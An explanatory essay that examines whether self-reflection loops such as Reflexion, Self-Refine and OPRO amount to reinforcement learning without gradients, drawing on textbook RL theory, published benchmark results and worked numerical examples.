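# Do self-reflection loops in language-model agents amount to reinforcement learning without gradients?

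## Reinforcement learning and what it takes to do it without gradients

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A system acts, receives a score for how well it did, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher later. A neural network usually adjusts by changing its weights, the numerical settings that determine its output. The direction of the change comes from a gradient, a calculation of how a small change in each weight would affect the expected score. Since 2023, researchers have also built procedures for language models, such as Reflexion, Self-Refine and OPRO, that use trial and error without changing the weights. Each is a *reflection loop*, in which a *frozen model* (a language model whose weights do not change while the procedure runs) attempts a task. An *evaluator* (unit tests, an answer key, the environment or a model acting as judge) assesses the attempt.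 The model then tries again with text derived from the assessment in its *context*, which is all the text it reads before answering.

For example, an agent in a simulated kitchen might have to chill a tomato in the fridge by typing commands and reading the results. On its first attempt, it walks to the counter but doesn't pick up the tomato. It carries on as though it had, opens the fridge, and runs out of steps. An evaluator marks the attempt as a failure. The model then reads the record of the attempt and writes a note that it never took the tomato and should do so next time before going to the fridge. The kitchen resets, the note is added to the model's context, and the second attempt succeeds. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) ran an agent on 134 household tasks of this kind. They found that without such notes the agent often tried to use items it wasn't holding, and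 that the notes removed almost all of these errors.

Shinn and colleagues call this "verbal" reinforcement. They define the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, as the model's weights together with its memory, so a new note changes the policy. They liken the note to a "semantic" gradient because it gives the agent a concrete direction in which to improve. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, instead think the loop resembles search guided by language, since the feedback reaches the model as a new instruction for the next revision. Which view is right depends on what reinforcement learning requires.

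### States, actions and expected return

Sutton and Barto, in the second edition (2018) of the field's standard textbook, formalise the problem as the control of a *Markov decision process* whose workings the learner does not fully know. At each step the agent is in a *state* s, which informally is whatever information it has about its surroundings. It takes an *action* a. The environment returns a *reward*, a single number, and a new state. The record of one attempt, with its observations, actions and outcome, is a *trajectory*. The *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is to find a policy with a high *expected return*:

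J(π) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T]

Here R₁ to R_T are the rewards the agent receives over an attempt of T steps, and E is the average over all the attempts the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. If the agent in the kitchen receives a reward of 1 for a chilled tomato and 0 otherwise, J is its success rate. *Policy improvement* is a change of policy that raises J.

These terms fit a language model at more than one scale. Song and colleagues treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and all the text so far as the state. In the kitchen example, it is more natural to treat each typed command as an action, and for a mathematics question, the whole answer can be a single action. The choice matters most when the reward comes late, as in the tomato example, where the mistake happened near the start and the failing mark arrived at the end. Sutton and Barto name delayed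 reward and trial-and-error search as the two features that most distinguish reinforcement learning.

Policy-gradient methods raise J by nudging the policy's parameters θ, which in a language model are the weights. The classic one is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. After an attempt it makes the following update for each action taken:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇π(a|s, θ) / π(a|s, θ)

The term ∇π(a|s, θ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action a more likely in state s. G is the total reward that followed the action, and α is a small step size. Dividing by π(a|s, θ) offsets the advantage that frequently chosen actions would otherwise have from being updated more often. The update makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that came after it.

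Suppose that in some state the agent picks up the tomato with probability 0.20, that a single parameter controls this probability through the standard logistic function, and that α is 0.5. If the agent picks up the tomato and the return is 1, one update raises the probability to about 0.27. If the return is 0, nothing changes. If the return is −1, the probability falls to about 0.14. The rule uses no information about why the attempt went well or badly, and reversing the sign of the reward would move the policy the other way. Any single update may be misleading, because a good outcome can follow a bad action by luck. Sutton and Barto derive that the updates point along the gradient of J on average, even if the agent does not know how its environment works. However, the method usually needs many attempts.

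### Evaluating a policy, then improving it

Most of the textbook's methods work less directly, through *value functions*. The value v(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its current policy. The action value q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the current policy. Policy iteration alternates between evaluation, which computes the values of the current policy, and improvement, which changes the policy to pick the action with the highest q in every state. The values are then out of date, so evaluation runs again. Sutton and Barto call any scheme in which evaluation and improvement interact *generalised policy iteration*, however finely the two are interleaved, and they regard almost all reinforcement learning methods as instances of it.

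The *policy improvement theorem* is the reason to expect this to work. Let π be the old policy with values v and q, and π′ a new one with values v′. If

q(s, π′(s)) ≥ v(s) for every state s,

then v′(s) ≥ v(s) for every state s, and if the first inequality is strict in some state, so is the second. The proof is short. If deviating once and then returning to the old policy does no harm, then deviating at the next step as well does no harm either, and repeating the argument at every later step turns the old policy into the new one. One of the textbook's examples is a small grid on which every move costs 1 until the agent reaches a corner exit. An agent that moves at random needs at least 14 moves on average from any square. A single improvement step, based on the values of that random policy, produces an agent that gets out in one to three.

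The guarantee holds only if the values are the true values of the current policy, the inequality holds in every state, and the state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* that textbook policy iteration also takes the true reward and transition functions as given, and that its convergence argument relies on finite numbers of states and actions. (In-context policy iteration, which they also describe, uses language models to approximate both functions.) Reflexion meets few of these conditions. It computes no action values, and one note can change the model's behaviour in many situations at once, for better in some and for worse in others. Shinn and colleagues list the lack of a formal guarantee among its disadvantages. Such a loop may well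 improve the policy, but the theorem gives no reason to assume so in advance, so each claim of improvement needs to be supported by measurement.

### Learning without derivatives

Policy iteration does not require gradients. In a small problem, evaluation fills in a table of values and improvement picks the largest entry in each row. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with noughts and crosses, where the learner keeps an estimate of the chance of winning from each position, starts most of these estimates at 0.5, and revises them over many games. Evaluation is simpler still in their blackjack example, which plays a fixed policy for 500,000 hands and averages the results recorded for each of 200 situations. These *tabular* methods are undisputedly reinforcement learning, and the textbook begins with them.

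Other methods use neither a gradient nor a value function. The cross-entropy method samples a batch of policies, runs each one, keeps the highest-scoring fraction, and samples the next batch from a distribution fitted to those policies. Evolution strategies add random noise to a policy's parameters, score the noisy copies, and shift the parameters towards the noise that scored well. This shift can be read as a rough estimate of a gradient, but it doesn't require differentiating the policy. Practitioners routinely apply both methods to reinforcement learning problems.

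Sutton and Barto group genetic algorithms, simulated annealing and similar techniques as "evolutionary methods". They accept that these methods can solve reinforcement learning problems and sometimes have advantages there, but leave them out of their textbook. The first edition, *Reinforcement Learning* (1998), also excludes them from its use of the term "reinforcement learning". Sutton and Barto object that evolutionary methods score a policy as a whole and ignore which states it passed through and which actions it chose. Their objection does not depend on the lack of a gradient.

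By that criterion, a reflection loop such as Reflexion does rather better than an evolution strategy, because the model reads the trajectory and can pick out the step that went wrong. Learning only between attempts doesn't count against the loop, since the textbook's Monte Carlo methods, including the blackjack averaging, also update only after an episode ends. The "without gradients" part of the question is not in dispute, because reinforcement learning has always included gradient-free methods. A critic who rejected Reflexion only because its weights stay fixed would have to reject the value table too.

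### Two readings of the question

In the first edition of their textbook, Sutton and Barto define reinforcement learning by the kind of problem to be solved, not by the techniques used to solve it, so any method that handles such problems well counts as a reinforcement learning method. They keep this rule in the second edition but warn that the name refers to a problem, a class of solution methods and a field of study, and that mixing up the problem with the methods causes a lot of confusion.

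If reinforcement learning is defined by the problem it addresses, self-reflection loops easily qualify. The kitchen has states, actions and a reward, and the loop helps the agent discover what works by trial and error. Liu and colleagues argue this way when they write that all the agents they examine for sequential decisions "are still RL agents" facing some Markov decision process. This is correct, but it mostly describes the kitchen. A script that reran the same model without notes until the environment reported success would arguably qualify too. Meeting this definition therefore doesn't show whether the agent learned anything from its rewards.

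The definition by mechanism is stricter. Sutton and Barto describe the reward signal as the primary basis for altering the policy. In REINFORCE, for example, the return multiplies the whole update. Even a very permissive definition keeps this requirement in some form. The Alignment Forum essay *reinforcement learning and linguistic convention* uses the term broadly enough to include supervised learning as a special case, and acknowledges that this is much broader than normal usage. Its one firm condition is that the algorithm receives its objective as numerical rewards.

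Reflexion may not meet the stricter standard. The failing mark signalled an error and prompted another try, but the content of the note came from the trajectory and from what the model already knew about kitchens. A model that had never seen the mark might have reread the same record, noticed the missing tomato and written the same note. In that case, the reward determined whether the policy changed but did not affect how it changed.

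Ordinary reinforcement learning also draws on more than the reward. Model-based methods learn from observations how the environment behaves and use this knowledge to plan, but the reward still determines which of the predicted futures the agent prefers. The mechanism reading should therefore require only that the reward determine which way the policy moves, not that all the information come from the reward.

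Song and colleagues propose a behavioural "duck test" for whether their own loop counts as reinforcement learning. The loop shows the model its past answers with numerical scores and no written advice. They look for rising reward, a trade-off between exploring and exploiting, gains as the record of attempts grows, and losses when the record is short or the rewards are missing. A model might do better with a longer record just because it can see which answers it has already given. The loss of performance without rewards is better evidence, because it bears on what caused the improvement.

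### Four tests

The mechanism reading breaks down into four tests, and a loop can pass some of them and fail others.

1. *The policy changes and stays changed.* After a REINFORCE update the new weights remain in place until another update alters them. In a frozen model any change lives in the context and lasts only as long as the text does. Reflexion, for instance, usually keeps between one and three notes. What matters is whether later attempts start from the altered policy, or whether the loop corrects one answer and then discards the correction.

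2. *The reward causes the direction of the change.* The way to check this is a *reward intervention*: leave the past attempts as they are, flip, randomise or remove their rewards, and see whether the model's next actions differ. REINFORCE would turn round if the rewards changed sign. If a loop goes on improving by the true measure when its rewards are false, something else is steering it, most likely the model's prior knowledge.

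3. *The agent explores.* To earn reward an agent must favour actions that have worked, but to find such actions it has to try some whose value it does not yet know. Sutton and Barto add that where outcomes depend partly on chance, the agent must try each action many times to get a reliable estimate. Rewording a failed plan is not exploration in this sense, and nor is random variation that the agent never learns from.

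4. *Expected reward rises on fresh attempts or fresh tasks.* The optimum itself is not required. Barto, in a handbook article also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, remarks that in practice continued improvement usually matters more than reaching optimal behaviour. But J is an average, and one good answer is a single draw. An agent with a fixed 30 per cent chance of success, given twelve independent tries, will succeed at least once about 98.6 per cent of the time without having learned anything. This bears on the best-known result for Reflexion, 130 of the 134 household tasks solved, because that figure counts every task completed at any point in the run of trials. The comparison agent, which also retried but wrote no notes, stopped gaining between the sixth and seventh trials, so the notes probably did more than buy extra draws. How much more would take a different measurement: freeze the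 notes, run the agent again from the start, and compare its success rate with that of the same model without them.

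## Reflexion, Self-Refine and OPRO step by step

Reflexion, Self-Refine and OPRO all date from 2023, and later work on reflection loops builds on them. The three methods differ in what they store and for how long, so they also differ in whether a changed policy remains after the run ends.

### Reflexion

Reflexion has three components. The *actor* is the language model that carries out the task, the *evaluator* scores the finished attempt, and the *self-reflection model*, also a language model, writes the notes. The memory starts empty, and each trial runs as follows:

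1. The actor works through the task step by step. Before each step it reads the task, the current attempt so far and any notes in memory.
2. The evaluator turns the whole trajectory into a score, usually just pass or fail.
3. If the attempt passes, or the trials have run out, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the existing notes, and writes a new note about what went wrong and what to do instead.
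5. The new note joins the memory. If the memory now exceeds its cap of one to three notes, the oldest drops out. The task resets and the next trial begins.

The score determines whether the loop stops, and it is also part of what the model reads before it writes a note. Shinn and colleagues describe the procedure as policy optimisation in natural language, with the notes as the part of the policy that changes. They warn that, like other policy optimisation, it can get stuck at a local optimum.

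Reflexion's comparison of a note to a "semantic" gradient is looser. A small enough step along a true gradient raises J, whereas a note is the model's diagnosis of one trajectory, and no calculation connects it to J. The note points the actor in a useful direction if the diagnosis is right, but it can make the next attempt worse if not.

The household tasks come from the ALFWorld benchmark, whose environment signals only that a task is complete, so the agent needs a rule for giving up. Shinn and colleagues wrote one by hand that counts an attempt as failed if the agent repeats an action and gets the same response more than three times, or takes more than 30 actions. With this rule and a memory of three notes, an agent built on GPT-3 solved 130 tasks within 12 trials. Its final success rate was about 22 percentage points higher than that of the agent that retried without notes.

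Shinn and colleagues also ran Reflexion on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The evaluator checks each answer against an answer key. A GPT-4 agent that could search Wikipedia improved from 39 to 51 per cent correct. Agents that retried without notes never solved a question they had failed the first time, even though their answers were sampled at random, so extra attempts explain little of this gain. In a variant that supplied the relevant passages, an agent that saw its last trajectory and wrote a reflection on it scored 8 percentage points higher than one that only saw the trajectory.

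For programming, the model writes up to six unit tests of its own and keeps a single note. It submits a program once its own tests pass, and the benchmark's hidden tests grade that one submission. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4 solved 80.1 per cent without the loop and 91.0 per cent with it. On 40 hard problems from the website LeetCode, the rate rose from 7.5 to 15 per cent, or three more problems. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the rate fell from 80.1 to 77.1 per cent because the model's own tests more often passed programs that were wrong.

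The gains have held up in replication. In *MAR*, Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 one retry on HumanEval, and its score rose from 81.7 to 89.4 per cent. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 rose from 32 to 44 per cent over five trials. The team also found that the logged notes often restated the original mistake on difficult problems.

A HumanEval score of 91 was a record in 2023, but small models now reach similar levels. In *ReflexiCoder* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained to revise its own code scored 87.8 per cent on HumanEval+, a different version of the benchmark, compared with 87.2 for GPT-5.1. The agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still follows Reflexion's design, including its loop and its memory of three notes.

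### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave a single model every role. The model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it. If x is the input, y the draft, f the feedback and M the model, the loop consists of three kinds of call:

y₀ = M(generation prompt, x)

f_t = M(feedback prompt, x, y_t)

y_{t+1} = M(refinement prompt, x, y₀, f₀, …, y_t, f_t)

The prompts contain examples of good feedback, each with the phrase or line at fault and a proposed change. In one example, the task is to write code that adds the numbers from 1 to N, and the draft adds them one at a time. The feedback is that this is slow and that the code could use the formula N(N+1)/2 instead, which the next draft does. Each refinement call includes all earlier drafts and feedback, so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop stops when the feedback indicates that the draft is good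 enough, or after four rounds.

Self-Refine receives no reward from outside the model. Normally the model criticises each draft only in text, and the loop returns the last draft. When the task is to invent an acronym, however, the model also scores each draft out of 25, and the loop returns the draft with the highest total. In one run the four drafts scored 11, 17, 12 and 17, so revision did not always raise the score.

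The loop raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. With the loop, GPT-4 sped up 36.0 per cent of programs, compared with 27.3 per cent without it. In a task that required a sentence containing up to 30 given words, the score rose from 15 to 45. Mathematics scores barely improved. The largest gain, from 25.4 to 74.6, was in writing dialogue, where GPT-4 judged which response was better. That is weaker evidence than a measured speed-up. Madaan and colleagues report that GPT-4's preferences on such tasks had a 68 to 82 per cent correlation with people's. They also ran blind human comparisons, in which they acted as the judges.

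To find out how much the feedback contributes, they replaced it with a generic instruction such as "improve the efficiency of the code", or removed it and simply let the model revise:

| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code (ChatGPT) | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review (ChatGPT) | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms (GPT-3.5) | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

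ChatGPT's first drafts scored 23.9 on the code task, so revising without feedback added 0.9 points and specific feedback added another 2.7. The content of the criticism therefore matters, most of all for sentiment. But the ablation varies how much advice the model writes for itself and involves no reward. All of that advice comes from knowledge the model already had.

Most of the improvement from Self-Refine came in the early rounds. Averaged over three models, the code score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after one round, then to 27.9 and 28.8. The sentence task score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7. Sentiment reversal improved more slowly, from 33.9 to 36.8 over three rounds. Because each round also gives the model another attempt, Madaan and colleagues compared the refined answer with four independent drafts from ChatGPT. Human judges still preferred the refined answer to all four, which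 suggests that the loop does more than generate extra candidates.

More recent models benefit less when they work alone. *RefineBench* (2025) is a set of 1,000 problems from 11 fields, each with a checklist for grading the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro started at about 31 per cent and gained only 1.8 points by refining its answers without guidance, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When given feedback aimed at their errors, proprietary models and large open ones reached near-perfect answers within five turns. So these models could correct their errors once told about them, but often failed to find them unaided.

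Madaan and colleagues say that one advantage of Self-Refine is that it doesn't use reinforcement learning. They describe reinforcement learning as a different way of using feedback, which optimises a numerical reward and updates the model's parameters.

### OPRO

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, put numerical scores at the centre of the loop. OPRO, short for Optimization by PROmpting, keeps a list of past solutions with their scores and asks the model for a better one. The prompt that contains this list is the *meta-prompt*. In their main experiments, each step works as follows:

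1. The program builds a meta-prompt from the 20 best solutions so far, sorted from worst to best, with a description of the problem and a request for a new solution that scores higher.
2. The model answers this meta-prompt eight times, with some randomness, and so proposes up to eight new solutions.
3. The program scores each proposal and adds it to the list.
4. The next step begins with the new best 20. The loop ends when the model no longer finds improvements or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

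The model writes no diagnosis. Any lesson from the past has to come from comparing the listed solutions and their scores.

A small regression problem shows how this can work. The model has to find two numbers, w and b, that fit a line to 50 data points. It is given only the pairs tried so far and the error of each, not the formula for the error. When the error fell as the pairs went from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of the tested models to propose (8, 4) next. This amounts to following a slope estimated from past errors, without computing a derivative.

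Yang and colleagues then tried the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every point and returns to the start. GPT-4 found the shortest route in all five test problems with 10 points, in four with 15, in two with 20 and in none with 50. Its routes were on average 1.4 per cent too long with 20 points and 11 per cent too long with 50. GPT-3.5's routes with 50 points were more than twice the optimal length. A simple rule that builds the route by inserting one point at a time beat every model with 50 points, with routes 9.8 per cent too long.

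Yang and colleagues did not design OPRO to compete with specialised solvers. It has difficulty partly because a large problem takes up a lot of the context, but they also saw that models made up function values instead of calculating them and proposed solutions already on the list. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) separates two sources of failure in such loops, since the model may misinterpret the structure of the problem, or interpret it correctly and make errors in execution. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) describes these optimisers as strong on problems that can be expressed in words or symbols and weak on continuous numerical ones.

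In OPRO's main application, each solution is an instruction, such as "Let's think step by step", that goes with every question in a set. A second model answers a sample of the questions using the instruction, and a program scores the instruction by counting the correct answers. For GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the sample was 3.5 per cent of the training questions, or about 260. Starting from "Let's solve the problem", the loop raised accuracy on this sample from 60.5 to 78.2 per cent within six steps. After 107 steps it produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."

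On the 1,319 test questions, which the loop had not used, this instruction scored 80.2 per cent with Google's PaLM 2-L answering, compared with 71.8 per cent for "Let's think step by step". The 80.2 per cent is slightly inflated, because Yang and colleagues chose the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pairing of models. The gain also depends on which model answers. With text-bison, another Google model, the best instruction scored 68.5 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for "Let's think step by step", and the best instruction that GPT-4 proposed scored only 62.7 per cent.

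Still, the instruction also raised PaLM 2-L's accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems that weren't used to find it, by about 10 points over "Let's think step by step". OPRO therefore has better evidence of policy improvement on new tasks than Reflexion or Self-Refine.

Three ablations bear on what drives the improvement.

Sorting the list from worst to best worked better than the reverse order or a random one. Yang and colleagues suggest that text near the end of the prompt influences the model most. If so, part of the reward's effect comes from where the program puts the good solutions. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reviews related work that found a stronger dependence on order, with models switching between almost uniform sampling and greedy choices as the order of the prompt changed.

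When the OPRO program removed the numerical scores but kept the solutions sorted, the model's proposals were worse, so the model uses some information in the scores. But this removes the reward signal only partly, since the order still reveals which solutions scored higher and the program still discards the low-scoring ones.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues had the model write 50 instructions in a single step, showing it only the starting instruction's score. None of the 50 beat "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8 per cent on the GSM8K test set. The full loop proposed eight instructions per step and by its fifth step had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3 per cent. On a set of questions about sport, the single step reached a test accuracy of 80.0 per cent, while the loop reached 84.5 per cent by its fourth step.

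OPRO's advantage in this last comparison can't come just from drawing more samples, because it had drawn fewer. The comparison leaves open how much the model contributes to the learning. The model may work out from the scores what makes an instruction good, or it may only produce variations on the instructions it is shown while the program selects among them, as in the cross-entropy method. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by changing the scores while keeping the list of instructions and its order the same.

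### Weaker models

All three loops depend on a capable model. Shinn and colleagues tried Reflexion with StarChat-beta, a weaker open model, and it solved 26 per cent of HumanEval problems with or without the loop. Madaan and colleagues tried Self-Refine with Vicuna-13B, which could write first drafts but often failed to produce feedback in the required format. Even when they supplied correct feedback, the model tended to repeat its draft or invent a conversation.

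In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024) ran OPRO on GSM8K, with each model both proposing the instructions and answering the questions. Compared with "Let's think step by step", OPRO's instruction lowered accuracy from 39.4 to 28.0 per cent for Llama-2-70B, from 37.5 to 32.1 for Mistral 7B, and from 32.8 to 31.2 for Llama-2-13B. Llama-2-7B was the only small model to improve, from 24.3 to 29.8. The larger Gemini-Pro improved from 71.3 to 76.9, but the search took 21 hours, compared with 4 for the fixed instruction.

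The small models' instructions look less like the product of understanding. The winning instruction for both Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B was "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with school mathematics. Llama-2-13B's results also depended on how the researchers phrased the request for a new instruction, with final accuracies ranging from 10.4 to 31.2 per cent across four phrasings. When Zhang and colleagues gave it the regression problem, its output was a request for help that described an unsuccessful attempt at gradient descent.

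These models are old, and today's small models may do better, but the pattern persisted into the next generation. Hazman, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation*, tested OPRO and two other methods with three relatively small models on four specialised tasks. They found that these methods made performance considerably worse in several cases. Their own method, which restricts the model to small edits and leaves the search to an evolutionary algorithm, improved performance on almost every combination of task and model.

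REINFORCE uses the same update formula for a weak policy as for a strong one. In a reflection loop, the model proposes its own changes, so a weak model is both a poor policy and a poor learner. This fits the suspicion that the improvement comes mostly from what the model already knows. But it isn't conclusive, because larger models could also be able to extract a pattern from a list of scores where smaller ones can't.

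### What is left when the loop ends

Self-Refine improves an answer without changing the model. While the loop works on one input, the earlier drafts and criticism stay in the context and change the probabilities of the next draft. The next input starts from the original prompts, with none of this text. One could call the entire loop a policy, and on most of the tasks it is a better one than writing a single draft. But this policy does not improve as it handles more inputs, because nothing it does on one input affects the next.

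Reflexion changes the policy between attempts, but only for the task at hand. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) points out that Reflexion's notes do not carry over to new sessions, so an agent can repeat a mistake it had already fixed. The procedure also stops at the first success. If an agent solves an ALFWorld task on its fourth trial, its policy may by then be much better than the one it started with, but the loop never runs that policy again.

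OPRO produces an instruction that anyone can attach to new questions. The answering model's policy improves, since the same weights give different probabilities over answers when the instruction changes. The scored list that shaped the proposals is no longer needed.

| | Reflexion | Self-Refine | OPRO, when it optimises instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it improves | Behaviour on one task | One answer | One instruction for many questions |
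| What the model reads next | The task, the current attempt and one to three notes | All earlier drafts and feedback for this input | The 20 best instructions with their scores, and a few example questions |
| What persists | Notes, until the task ends | Only the finished answer | The best instruction |
| Who scores | A fixed rule, an answer key, unit tests or a model | The same model, usually in words | A program that counts a model's correct answers |
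| When it stops | The evaluator accepts the attempt, or trials run out | The feedback approves the draft, or after four rounds | No further improvement, or a limit on steps |
| Closest counterpart in reinforcement learning | A policy update after each episode, without a formula for the update | Deliberation before a single action, with no policy update | The cross-entropy method, with a language model proposing the next batch |

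## How a change of text changes the policy

A reflection loop changes the policy only through the context, so a formula for the policy has to include the text. Let M be the model, s the current situation, and c the part of the context that the loop can alter, such as Reflexion's notes or OPRO's instruction. The policy is then

π_c(a|s) = M(a | c, s)

which is the probability that M produces action a after reading c and s. REINFORCE would keep the text and move the weights from θ to θ′. A reflection loop keeps the weights and moves the text from c to c′, which replaces the policy π_c with π_c′ in every situation where the new text makes a difference.

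Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, split this move into two stages:

c_{t+1} = f(c_t, g(τ_t, r_t, c_t))

The reflector g reads the trajectory τ, the reward r and the current text, and writes a diagnosis. The editor f applies the diagnosis to the text. Both are usually language models. Vassilyev and colleagues compare g to calculating a gradient (others call g's output a "textual gradient") and f to an optimiser's step along that gradient. They call the analogy "functional, not formal", for much the same reasons that Reflexion's "semantic" gradient is a loose comparison.

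### What text can reach

Text changes in whole tokens. Liu and colleagues define language as all sequences of at most L tokens from a finite vocabulary. On that definition, a frozen model has a finite but very large set of policies, one for each text that fits in its context. In REINFORCE, a small enough α can lower the probability of an action from 0.60 to only 0.59. A note can include an instruction to use the action slightly less often, but "slightly" doesn't specify a change in probability.

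However, text can change the policy substantially after one attempt. The note about the tomato contains a complete rule, to pick up an object before carrying it anywhere, and the model can immediately apply that rule to states it has never visited.

The loop also cannot raise J above the highest value that any available text can produce. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, but reflection can help only if some text raises the probability of a good action from negligible to usable. The highest achievable J can be well above what the model achieves unprompted, because text can supply facts that the weights lack, such as the documentation of a new programming interface.

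Vassilyev and colleagues argue that the ceiling matters less than it used to. They say early prompt optimisation looked for wording that would bring out knowledge the model already had, whereas current models follow instructions well enough for the text to carry strategies learned from experience. On their hardest test, a set of web research questions called BrowseComp+, the best texts raised one small agent's score from 28.9 to 40.0 per cent and another's from 40.7 to 56.4. These are real gains on questions the loop had not used for its updates, but many failures remained. Nobody can try every text, so it is hard to tell whether those failures lie beyond the ceiling or the search missed a better text.

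### Three strategies and one failure

A small example shows how the two kinds of update differ. Suppose an agent attempts a task by choosing strategy A, B or C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only C works, and it earns a reward of 1, so the expected reward J is 0.100.

A softmax policy gives each strategy a number called a *logit*, and the probability of a strategy is proportional to the exponential of its logit. The gradient of J with respect to the logits is

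- for A: −0.1 × 0.6 = −0.06
- for B: −0.1 × 0.3 = −0.03
- for C: 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09

An exact policy-gradient step of size 1 adds these values to the logits. The table compares the result with the effects of two notes that the model follows perfectly.

| | A | B | C (equals expected reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| One exact gradient step | 0.585 | 0.302 | 0.113 |
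| Note: "A failed, do not use it" | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| Mistaken note that rules out C | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |

The correct note raises expected reward, J, by 0.15, while one gradient step raises it by about 0.013. Raising J above 0.25 would take six such steps. But most of the note's advantage comes from the model obeying it. If the note cut A's weight by only a fifth, J would rise to about 0.114, hardly better than after one gradient step.

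The comparison also favors the gradient, because an exact step requires knowing which strategy earns a reward, and an agent doesn't know this after one attempt. Nine times out of ten it has tried A or B and received 0, and REINFORCE without a baseline then leaves the logits unchanged. In the remaining case it has tried C, and a single update raises J to 0.308. The average change to the logits over all these cases equals the gradient above, but most attempts contribute nothing to it.

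A *baseline* is a reference value, such as the average reward so far, that the method subtracts from each return. With a baseline of 0.1, a failed attempt with A counts as −0.1, and the update lowers A's probability and raises C's to 0.102. So REINFORCE can learn from failure, but slowly. With a reflection, the agent can use the same failure immediately, because the model has the information that it tried A, that A didn't work and that there are alternatives. If every note is accurate and stays in the context, the agent will find C by its third attempt at the latest.

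A mistaken note lowers J, but its worse effect is that an agent that never tries C can't collect evidence that the note is wrong. A softmax policy keeps every probability above zero, so an agent using one can still try C later. For the same reason, sometimes ignoring notes protects an agent from a bad note, though it also weakens the effect of a good one.

Even a rather poor reflector would help on average. Suppose it wrongly rules out C with probability m and otherwise correctly rules out A. The average J after the note is then 0.25 × (1 − m), which is above 0.100 as long as m is below 0.6. However, the runs in which it rules out C would be stuck at zero.

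This is harder when outcomes depend on chance. If C works only half the time, the agent may try C, fail and write that C failed. The note is true of that attempt but harmful if the agent treats it as a general rule. REINFORCE's small steps limit the damage from one unlucky attempt. A reflection loop lacks this protection unless the agent expresses some doubt in its notes.

### Policy iteration inside a prompt

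A frozen model can also take part in a more conventional algorithm. Brooks, Walls and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration*, built the closest match to the textbook's policy iteration. Their method writes no reflections. It keeps a record of the agent's steps, each with its observation, action, reward and a mark for whether the episode ended. The agent chooses each action as follows:

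1. For every available action, the program begins an imagined episode with that action.
2. The model predicts whether the episode ends, what reward follows and what the agent sees next. Its prompts contain past steps in which the agent took the same action.
3. The model chooses the next imagined action. This time the prompt contains parts of the agent's recent trajectories, so the model roughly imitates the current policy.
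4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model predicts the end. It adds up the imagined rewards, with less weight on later ones, and uses the total as its estimate of q(s, a).
5. The program carries out the action with the highest estimate in the real environment and adds the result to the record.

Steps 1 to 4 evaluate the current policy and step 5 improves on it. The better behaviour then enters the record, and the model imitates it in later imagined episodes, so the value estimates come to reflect the improved policy.

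In the simplest test environment, the agent stands on a line of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. It can move left, move right or try for the goal. Trying ends the episode and gives a reward of 1 at position 4 and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the agent is at position 3 and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.8. Trying immediately is worth 0. Moving right and then trying is worth 0.8. Moving left first is worth 0.8³, or about 0.51, because the agent must then move right twice before trying. The agent therefore moves right.

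Brooks and colleagues tested the method on six small tasks of this kind, with four runs each. It was the only method they tried that learned good policies on all six. One alternative was tabular Q-learning, which keeps a value for each state and action. Another replaced the model's predictions with a search for a matching step in the record. Both had trouble with situations the agent hadn't met, whereas the model could generalise to them. A third alternative acted at random until it had three successes and then imitated successful trajectories. In a miniature version of Space Invaders, it rarely succeeded and so had little to imitate. The full method learned to shoot one alien, then built on this to shoot both.

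The tasks were tiny, and only the largest of the five models, a version of OpenAI's Codex, learned consistently. The others managed at most the task with a line of eight positions.

Brooks and colleagues argue that if the model correctly infers the environment's transitions and the current policy's action probabilities, the imagined episodes give unbiased estimates of value, and the convergence proof of policy iteration then applies to their method. They prove no theorem of their own. But if the model wrongly predicted a reward of 1 for trying at position 3, the estimate would be 1, higher than the 0.8 for moving right, and the program would choose a useless action. The model did make unreliable predictions in the harder environments, so Brooks and colleagues added hints to the prompts, such as whether the current position was the goal.

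The policy improvement theorem requires true values, and even an unbiased estimate can differ from the true value. The method runs one imagined episode per action, so its estimates are noisy and the highest may belong to the wrong action.

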